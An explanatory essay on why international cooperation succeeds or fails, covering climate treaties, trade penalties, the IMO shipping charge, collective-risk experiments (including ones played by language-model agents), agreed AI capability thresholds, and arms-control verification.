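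Cheap substitutes also helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, and the companies that made the ozone-depleting chemicals were best placed to sell them. States had a further reason to act because ozone loss would have caused many deaths from skin cancer. LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required?* argues that the United States, Europe and Japan each stood to gain much more than they paid, so the treaty began as an easy case and became more demanding later. These advantages make it hard to know how much the trade ban contributed. Barrett grants that conditions were unusually favourable, but thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. He also cites an estimate that by 2007 Montreal had reduced greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to, because many of the chemicals Montreal bans also warm the planet.

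The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared that industry would move to countries without limits. Developing countries joined but had no limits to meet. Russia's limit was its 1990 level. Its emissions were already 29% below that by 2005, so it could sell the difference to countries that needed it.

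Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the following period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could insist on one loose enough to absorb the penalty. It could also miss the target again and carry the penalty forward. Canada's target was to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it. In 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving the protocol.

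In 2016 Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and had targets for the whole first period had met them, nine of them by buying credits. Much of the fall in these countries' emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, which had nothing to do with the treaty. World carbon dioxide emissions rose by 32% between 1988 and 2004 and kept rising. Kyoto is therefore an example of a treaty that most members kept but that changed little.

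Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, reports its progress and makes a new pledge every five years. The argument for this design is that countries can start with steps they are willing to take anyway and attempt harder ones as trust grows. LibreTexts compares this approach with trade policy, where governments first cut the tariffs that were hurting their own economies and only decades later created the WTO, with its binding rules. A joint announcement by the United States and China in 2014 showed other countries that the two largest emitters were starting to act, and encouraged them to make serious pledges.

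In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, down from the 3 to 3.5°C expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the treaty, because solar and wind power became much cheaper. The United States left the treaty in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN climate summit in Turkey that November ended without an agreement.

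### Climate clubs and border charges

Barrett distinguishes two ways to use trade in a climate treaty. A government can charge imports for the emissions from making them, so that its producers do not lose business to competitors in countries with weaker rules. Or it can penalise a country for staying out of the treaty, whatever it exports.

William Nordhaus chose a general penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions under tariffs from 0 to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, no club that did much to cut emissions was stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in most regions, but at $100 even a 10% tariff could not bring in all of them. A higher carbon price makes membership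 more expensive without raising the cost of staying out, which depends on how much a region trades.

Members of the club have some reason to apply the tariff, because a modest tariff can benefit the country that imposes it if nobody retaliates. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation against the club, but this would require consent from many of the countries the tariff would hit. Barrett warns that other countries might see such a tariff as illegitimate and start a trade war. The G7 countries founded a "Climate Club" in 2022, but it has no tariff on outsiders, so Nordhaus's idea remains untested.

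Since January 2026, the EU has required importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity to pay for the carbon dioxide released in production, with the first payments due in 2027. The charge is tied to the price of the emissions permits that European producers need. It will rise until 2034 as the EU phases out free permits for its own producers.

Suppose a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and a permit for each tonne of emissions costs €80. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160. If the steelmaker has already paid a carbon tax of €30 per tonne of emissions at home, the importer owes only €100. The exporting country can therefore keep €60 that would otherwise go to Europe, which gives its government a reason to tax carbon itself.

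This incentive covers only what a country sells to Europe. A foreign coal plant that supplies local homes pays nothing, so most free riding goes unpenalised. The charge is also hard to calculate, because making two identical steel bars in the same country can produce very different emissions depending on where the mills got their electricity. Nordhaus's tariff avoids that calculation and covers far more trade, but it penalises even foreign factories that are cleaner than their European rivals.

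### The shipping charge

Ships emit nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, mostly far from any country's territory. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft charge on these emissions by 63 votes to 16. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), the charge would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which account for over 85% of shipping emissions.

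The draft set two limits on the emissions from each unit of a ship's fuel, and both would tighten over time. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the stricter limit and the looser one, and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

Shipping is a promising field for a self-enforcing rule. Under the IMO's pollution treaty, members apply its standards to every ship that calls at their ports, including those registered in countries outside the treaty. An owner who refused to comply would therefore lose access to most of the world's trade.

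Governments were due to adopt the charge in October 2025. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported it (Head Topics, *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year*, 2026). Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and won by 57 votes to 49. Postponement needed only a simple majority, rather than the two-thirds required for adoption.

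Unlike Barrett's penalties, which fall on states that stay out, these threats were aimed at states that wanted to join. In the five-state example, each member of the three-state treaty gains only 2, so an outsider that can impose a loss of more than 2 on each of them can destroy it. A treaty among willing states is therefore vulnerable to a powerful opponent, especially while the members' gains are small or distant.

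The proposal survived another meeting in spring 2026 unchanged, although National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the United States had asked the IMO to stop considering it. By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But talks in London ended on 4 December without a deal. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), a Reuters report, says any charge will now come in 2029 at the earliest, and ships might first have to comply in 2030.

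Delegates did approve a compromise text as a basis for further talks in April 2027. The text would replace the two limits with a single limit that later splits in two, but it does not set the targets. It would also let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into a common fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that these investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be "the last to benefit", because companies would choose the most profitable projects.

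Barrett expects free riding to take this form in a treaty that tries to satisfy everyone. The terms become weak enough for every country to accept, so none has to stay outside. A weak rule that covers every ship may still be better than a strict one that only a few countries apply, since owners can easily move their ships to other routes. But if the new text lets companies make money by breaking the limits, wide membership will not help much.

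### What 224 studies found

Barrett's conclusions come from a model and from a few well-known treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for statistical evidence on treaties of every kind. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

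Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect. Some may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour, but this result is uncertain because nearly every country has ratified the convention, leaving few for comparison.

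Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features that treaties outside trade and finance might include: procedures for complaints, for oversight and for transparency, and enforcement, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they deal with trade or finance.

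The evidence for that advice is limited. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that only two of the five environmental treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms, and that none of the other 28 treaties outside trade and finance did. We can't tell from two environmental treaties what enforcement would do for human rights or arms control. Governments may also agree to penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. And the average effect across treaties can hide a success as large as the Montreal Protocol's.

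Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers behind the analysis. That fits the steel dispute, since a country that loses access to a market can close its own in return. The analysis also found that treaties tended to achieve less when more countries negotiated them. Poirier suggests that small groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. A simpler reason, from the model, is that free riding takes a larger share of the possible gain as the number of countries grows.

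Barrett had reached a similar view of treaty design by examining several hundred agreements. Many had no credible way to secure compliance, according to *Prisoners to me, me, me* (2003), a Times Higher Education review of his book *Environment and Statecraft*.

### Repeated dealing, norms and politics at home

The three-member result comes from a model in which states choose only once, but real states deal with one another for decades. In the five-state example, a state that skips its safeguard gains 6 this year. If the other four then abandon theirs for good, it loses 10 every year afterwards. Any state that cares much about next year would keep its promise. In game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation this way.

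But the other four would get nothing if they carried out their threat, and would still gain 6 each if they continued without the cheat. The cheat can expect them to continue, and so can still benefit from their four safeguards. Ostrom's irrigators and fishers did not use such a threat either.

Barrett's 1994 article includes a second model, in which states deal with one another indefinitely and can renegotiate after someone cheats. It too implies that a treaty can do little when many countries share the problem. Renegotiation is a realistic assumption, since members of the Montreal Protocol revised it several times in its first decade. Repeated dealings help more when few countries are involved, because neighbours who share a river or a sea meet often and can return one another's favours and injuries more easily than 190 countries can.

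Another objection is that governments usually keep their treaties even when nobody can punish them. A state that breaks its word may also find it harder to make agreements later. But some scholars think compliance is high because governments promise only what they would have done anyway. Barrett adds that the norm of keeping treaties can make members feel bound to obey, but does not oblige any state to join. Canada could also leave Kyoto lawfully.

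Hoffman and colleagues found some evidence that norms influence governments. Treaties had their largest measured effects around the time governments signed them, much smaller effects at ratification, and none when the treaties came into legal force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman thinks negotiating may change what governments regard as acceptable, but governments may also sign when they have already decided to change. Either way, the attention around a signing is unlikely to make governments keep a difficult promise for decades.

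Domestic politics is a more serious omission. The model treats each state as one actor with fixed gains and losses, but these can change with an election. The United States left the Paris Agreement under one president and rejoined under the next, with the same climate and much the same economy. A self-enforcing agreement therefore has to survive changes of leadership as well as attempts to free ride.

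Domestic interests can also strengthen a treaty. Companies that could sell substitutes had reason to support the ozone rules, and LibreTexts argues that a climate agreement should also help to build domestic coalitions that favour further action. Some of the shipping industry already wants a global rule. The International Chamber of Shipping was disappointed by the failure in December, since companies hesitate to invest in cleaner ships and fuels until they know the rules. Delay may weaken that support, because large ships last about 25 years and owners who order conventional ones now will have more reason to oppose a charge later.

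## Cooperation to avoid a catastrophic threshold

The three-member limit on treaties comes from a model in which every safeguard adds the same amount of protection. But some dangers have a threshold. A fish stock, for example, can shrink for years and still recover, but below a critical size it dies out. If a small shortfall by one country would bring disaster on everyone, including that country, it may no longer want to free ride.

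### The collective-risk experiment

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested this idea with groups of six students, each with €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account without talking to the others. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left, and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

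A player who gave €2 in every round would pay an equal share of the target and keep €20. The table compares this with what a player would keep, on average, if nobody gave anything.

| Chance of losing everything | Kept if all give €20 | Expected if all give nothing | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

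The failures at 10% risk are not surprising, because the players did better by taking the risk. At 50% they had nothing to gain on average by reaching the target. In the 90% condition, which is the real test, every player stood to be much better off if the group succeeded, but half the groups still failed.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) thinks the main reason was almost certainly that the players could not talk. At 90% the game is an assurance game, so each player needed a reason to believe the others would pay.

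Barrett argues that a treaty would easily solve this problem. Suppose all six players agree to give €20 each and one then withdraws. The other five can give €84 between them, leaving the last €36 to the player who withdrew. That player can pay the €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €4 on average. Either way, withdrawing is worse than staying in and keeping €20. The other five are better off, because each pays €16.80 instead of €20.

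This depends on who can commit first. If the sixth player can convince the others that he will never pay, the five do best by giving €24 each and keeping €16, and he keeps his €40. Barrett assumes that the treaty's members can commit because international law treats treaties as binding. A powerful country that refuses to take part might be just as convincing.

### Why the location of the threshold matters

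Even when everyone knows where the threshold is, a country has reason to do its share only if the loss from crossing it is large enough. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together cut pollution by 600 units to avoid a disaster. Collectively, they should make the cuts if each would lose at least 50 in the disaster. But a country that abandoned its own 30-unit cut would save about 450 and give up only 29 in other benefits, so it has reason to make the cut only if it would lose about 421 or more in the disaster. If the loss is between 50 and 421, the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

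When nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, free riding becomes harder to prevent. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg designed a game that shows why. Each of ten players can buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for 10 cents each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip pays 5 cents to each player, whoever bought it. If the group buys fewer chips than a threshold number, every player loses €15.

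Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each. The tenth player's fifteenth chip costs €1 and returns only 5 cents directly, but he loses €15 without it, so he buys it.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Including the 5 cents that every chip returns to each player, the buyer of a €1 chip gets back 20 cents. The ten players together get back €2, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player gains by not buying the €1 chips. If they all reason this way, the group has at most 100 chips and disaster is certain. Even a 10-cent chip then returns only 5 cents to its buyer, so a purely selfish player buys nothing.

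If the range is R chips wide, one chip reduces a player's expected loss by €15/R, so each chip matters more when the range is narrower. This reduction covers the remaining 95 cents of the chip's cost only if R is no more than 15.8. The players should therefore cooperate only when the range is narrower than that.

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does not have this effect. If the threshold is known to be 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the last chip still saves its buyer an average of €15.

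### Testing the theory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tried four versions of this game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with ten groups of ten for each version. Before buying chips, every player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount. The others could see these figures, but they weren't binding. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined it after everyone had bought their chips.

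| Threshold | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average group total pledged | Average group total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed more and pledged slightly more than when it was known, but they bought about half as many chips. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player fell far short of their pledge. With an uncertain threshold, most players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, and they described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant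 difference.

The theory made one wrong prediction, that players facing an uncertain threshold would buy no chips. Many bought their ten cheap ones, which was generous but not enough to avoid the disaster.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the width of the range, keeping its centre at 150 and the loss at €15.

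| Range for the threshold | Groups that eliminated the danger | Groups that only reduced it | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 6 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups. The new evidence therefore comes from the three rows between them, and it fits the theory fairly well. Every group at least reduced the danger when the range was 10 chips wide, and none did when it was 20. But the theory predicted that groups would eliminate the danger when the range was 10, and six of the ten left some risk.

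The dividing line of 15.8 depends on this game's payoffs. If the disaster cost each player €95 instead of €15, an extra chip would be worth buying anywhere between 100 and 200. A large enough loss can therefore support cooperation even when the threshold is very uncertain, as long as each player expects to suffer the loss personally.

### Messages, unequal players and AI agents

Other researchers have changed the rules of the original experiment. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used groups of 3, 7 and 11 people and let some of them exchange very limited messages about their feelings and expectations. Even these messages helped, which supports Barrett's explanation of why so many of the silent groups failed.

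A group can avoid the disaster and still treat some of its members unfairly, because the threshold sets only the total they must raise, not who should pay. At a 90% risk, a player in the original game is better off giving anything up to €36 than letting the group fail, so many unequal divisions of the €120 are stable. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between €20 and €60, and the burden fell unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions from poorer players.

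Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, had people choose a simple program to play for them at a 90% risk. For example, one program gave 2 units of the game's currency every round, and another gave only when the others had given little. These groups cooperated more than groups of people who played for themselves, perhaps because people who had chosen a program could not change course out of fear halfway through. The effect was weaker when three people played alongside three programs. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the study had only 12 all-human groups and 15 groups of chosen programs.

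Language models behave less predictably than these programs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play the same game at risks from 0% to 100%. Four of them gave roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Some models were therefore more reliable than the students at high risk, but they gave just as readily at 10%, when the target was not worth reaching. Four of the five also gave money at 0%, when there was nothing to prevent. Several models correctly identified the better strategy when asked but hardly changed what they gave.

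When players habitually contribute only an equal share of the target, the group can fail if one player gives less. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one of the six was replaced by a copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually gave nothing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. A model's success in groups of its own copies is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in groups with other models. Huynh and colleagues tested only five models, with ten games in most conditions, and small changes in the instructions sometimes changed the results.

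Competition among users could also favour less cooperative agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for several such games, some to help the group and others to help only the player. Among 512 simulated users who tended to copy whoever earned more, selfish strategies took over when the games had large groups, and everyone ended up with little. In their version of the collective-risk game, the group avoids disaster if half the players contribute. One player among 64 rarely decides the outcome, so contributing usually only lowers that player's own payoff.

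### What laboratory disasters leave out

The human players in these games were mostly students, and they risked only going home with less money. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. Officials facing a real catastrophe might be more careful, but they would also have to answer to voters and companies that did not want to pay. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

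The players also knew the rules, the payoffs and the range in which the threshold lay. They could see what everyone had contributed, and a spinning wheel resolved the remaining uncertainty within minutes. Governments negotiating over a real danger have none of this information for certain, and they cannot start again with a new group if they misjudge the danger. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how uncertainty changes people's incentives than of how often governments will succeed.

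### When people disagree about whether the danger exists

Everyone in the chip game accepted that there was a threshold somewhere, but AI experts disagree about whether catastrophe becomes likely beyond some level of capability, and about what that level would be.

People who doubt the danger are like players in Milinski's experiment who face a lower risk of disaster. If all six players agreed that the chance of disaster was 90% and knew the threshold, they would still be in an assurance game. But if two of them think the chance is only 10% and refuse to pay, the other four have to give €30 each to reach the €120 target. That leaves each of them €10, which is more than the €4 they could otherwise expect. If a third player refuses, the remaining three would have to give all their money to reach the target, so they do better to give nothing. Since a player who refuses keeps the full €40 as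 long as the others reach the target, even someone who privately accepts the danger has a reason to claim not to believe in it.

AI developers and governments face this doubt and are also uncertain where the threshold is. The best argument for expecting them to cooperate anyway is that an AI catastrophe could be enormous, so each of them might benefit from cooperating even if it only slightly reduced the probability of catastrophe. This argument is more convincing for a large country, which would lose its own people, than for a company, which can lose only what it owns. It also gives little reason to expect cooperation from decision-makers who think the chance of catastrophe is close to zero.

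Better science could narrow the disagreement. Tests for dangerous abilities might show that a model is close to causing serious harm, just as researchers hope to detect warning signs before an ecosystem collapses. But in the 2014 experiment, when the range of possible thresholds narrowed from 100 chips to 30, people were more honest about their pledges, yet no group avoided catastrophe. Barrett also warns that such signals can be wrong, and may appear only when it is too late or too expensive to change course.

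### Agreed capability thresholds

If there is no clear natural threshold, developers or governments could agree on one, such as a checkpoint for models that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate. Everyone would then know what the agreement required, and a developer could no longer excuse itself by saying that the real danger starts at a higher level of capability.

Governments tried something similar with the climate in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, which adopted a limit of 2°C of warming. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the pledges countries made under the accord virtually guaranteed that warming would exceed the limit. They argue that only a threshold set by science rather than politics would be credible. Countries know that slightly exceeding a political limit won't bring immediate disaster on them.

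The same is true in the chip game. Suppose the threshold lies between 100 and 200, and all ten players agree to buy 20 chips each. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips saves €10 and expects to lose €2, and the agreement changes neither figure. Players who want an agreement that others will accept may also set the target too low. In the 2012 experiment, only about a third of those facing an uncertain threshold proposed 200, the only target certain to be safe, and many thought a lower figure would be more credible.

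Barrett jokes that countries could solve the problem by building a "Doomsday Machine" that set off a catastrophe once atmospheric greenhouse gases reached a specified concentration. A penalty can have the same effect more safely. In the chip game, a fine of more than 95 cents for every chip short of 20 would make buying all 20 the better choice for each player, whatever the others did and wherever the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for the climate and cite the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as a model.

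An agreed capability threshold could therefore work without agreement on where the real danger begins, if a developer lost more than it gained by crossing it. The penalty might be suspending a model or cutting off access to advanced chips. Someone would also have to measure how close each developer was to the limit. Barrett and Dannenberg only had to count the chips that players contributed in their experiment, but nobody outside a company may have seen its most capable model.

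## Arms control and inspection

A penalty does not deter a party that expects to break an agreement undetected. This problem is severe for governments that limit their weapons, because inspections by the other side may reveal secrets that keep a country safe. Over about a century of arms control, governments have destroyed thousands of missiles while the other side watched, but one government also ran a huge banned weapons programme for years without having to stop.

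### Why enemies limit their weapons

In a 1960 essay, reprinted as Schelling (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling recommended "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely, or less violent if it came. He saw this as a much wider field than disarmament. In 1961, he and Morton Halperin set out three aims in *Strategy and Arms Control*. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, lists them as avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of any war that breaks out.

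None of these aims requires rivals to trust each other. Two states with 100 missiles each might be just as safe with 50 each, and both would save money. They might also agree to give up a weapon that is easy to destroy on the ground, since its owner has to fire it early in a crisis or risk losing it.

Arms control could save states a lot of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) report that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. They ask why states so seldom agree to spend less.

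### How long a breach stays hidden

Suppose two rivals decide each year whether to keep to an arms limit. Each gets 3 if both keep to it and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The threat to resume the arms race deters both from cheating. This threat is easier to believe than a threat to stop cutting emissions, because a state whose rival is arming gets 1 by arming too and 0 by holding back. But the threat deters a state less if it expects to renegotiate after cheating.

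The threat takes effect only once the other side finds out. Let T be the yearly payoff from undetected cheating (5), R the payoff from mutual restraint (3) and P the payoff from mutual rivalry (1). Let δ be the weight a state puts on next year compared with this year, so that a δ of 0.9 makes a payoff of 10 next year worth 9 today. If cheating stays hidden for L years, the cheat gets T in each of those years and P in every later year. The first L years carry a share 1 − δ^L of the total weight and all later years carry δ^L. A state therefore does at least as well by keeping the limit if

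R ≥ (1 − δ^L)T + δ^L·P,

which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 0.5. The table shows how patient a state must be for the limit to hold.

| Years before the other side finds out | Lowest δ that keeps the bargain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.95 |

A government with a δ of 0.9 would keep to the limit if it expected a breach to be exposed within six years, but not if it expected exposure to take seven. Inspectors don't have to be certain of finding a breach, because the same chance of about 11% every year is enough to deter that government.

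This works only if the arms race that follows is even. A breach may leave the cheat permanently ahead, so that it gets more than 1 a year after discovery. If it gets 2, the right-hand side rises to two-thirds, and five years of secrecy require a δ of 0.92. If it gets 3, the same as it would get by keeping the limit, the right-hand side is 1, and no state that discounts the future at all will be deterred. Finding the breach after one year instead of five then makes no difference, because the punishment leaves the cheat no worse off than compliance would. In that case, detection helps only if it comes while the others can still stop the weapon.

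### When inspection helps an attacker

The obvious way to shorten L is to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which may arm while the other watches. Without inspectors, the watching state relies on spies and satellites, and an agreement is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by agreeing, G is what the new weapon is worth to the cheat compared with being caught, and k is what the effort costs. The left side is the reward for good behaviour multiplied by the chance of losing it, which is 37% if λ is 10% and τ is 30%. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. A state with skilled weapons engineers has a higher λ, so others have to watch it more closely.

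Inspectors raise τ. If they learned only whether the state was arming, some level of imperfect inspection would always support an agreement in this model, however tempting the weapon. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how strong its defences are and what else is stored there. If inspection reveals enough of this, the inspecting state may prefer to attack, or to build up its own forces, instead of keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that it invites an attack, and for some weapons no arrangement does both.

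Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as a sign that he still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

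Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. The claim about inspection is well supported by recordings of Saddam's meetings, in which officials discussed the danger from inspectors. The claim about war is less certain, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to invade. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Iraq Survey Group's search after the invasion as evidence that complete inspection was practical, but that search took place under military occupation, so it doesn't show what a government still in power could have allowed.

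The great powers met the same difficulty between the world wars. In treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, they limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to accept inspection. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the head of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard." France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might then have stopped believing that promise.

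These two cases and the Cold War account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so a trade-off that appears in all three is probably common. But it may not have decided the outcome every time. Japan abandoned the naval treaties in the 1930s because its aims had changed, even though countries could still count each other's battleships.

### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

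Jane Vaynman returned to the question with another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They note that almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, and ask how easily an observer can tell the two apart and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A weapon that looks like a civilian product needs closer inspection, but inspection is riskier when the technology has many uses, because inspectors will see more than what they came to check.

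They examined 24 technologies. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: treaties that rely on spying or limited visits |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical weapons: treaties with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: no treaties limiting them |

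Long-range missiles show that the prospects for arms control can change while the weapon remains just as important. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them and wanted to inspect Soviet launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for missiles and spacecraft. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which capped the number of launchers. In the earlier article, Coe and Vaynman credited better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that instead stressed the growing differences between the rockets. Both changes probably helped.

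Anti-satellite weapons are hard to ban because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. By 1984 the Reagan administration had decided that nobody could verify a complete ban and that inspections would reveal too much about other American systems.

The theory fits most of the 29 cases, but its authors decided how to classify each technology. They give modern biological and chemical weapons the same ratings: hard to distinguish from civilian products, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they predict that arms control will fail for biological weapons and has modest prospects for chemical ones. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty has none.

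Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst group because military systems will look like civilian ones and both will be everywhere. That forecast is about the software, but states might find it easier to monitor the computing power used to train it.

### Four treaties and their records

| Treaty | What it limits | How members check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons in all but five member states | International inspectors account for nuclear material | Nine states have the bomb; inspectors missed Iraq's programme before 1991 |
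| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each side inspected the other until 2001 | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States left in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | International inspectors watch stocks being destroyed and visit factories | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria kept using chemical weapons |
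| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspection | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |

**Nuclear safeguards.** A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members run such plants but requires those without nuclear weapons to accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Vaynman and Volpe think states could accept these checks because nuclear plants are separate from a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not expect the inspectors to learn much about the West German army.

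To catch hidden cheating, the IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. It sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how much work remains before the material can be used in a bomb.

| Material | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1 month |
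| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 1 year |

Even a perfect inspection carried out on schedule might come too late for the most dangerous material. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of plutonium metal within one month, but it estimates that a state could turn the metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. The amount needed is also small, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

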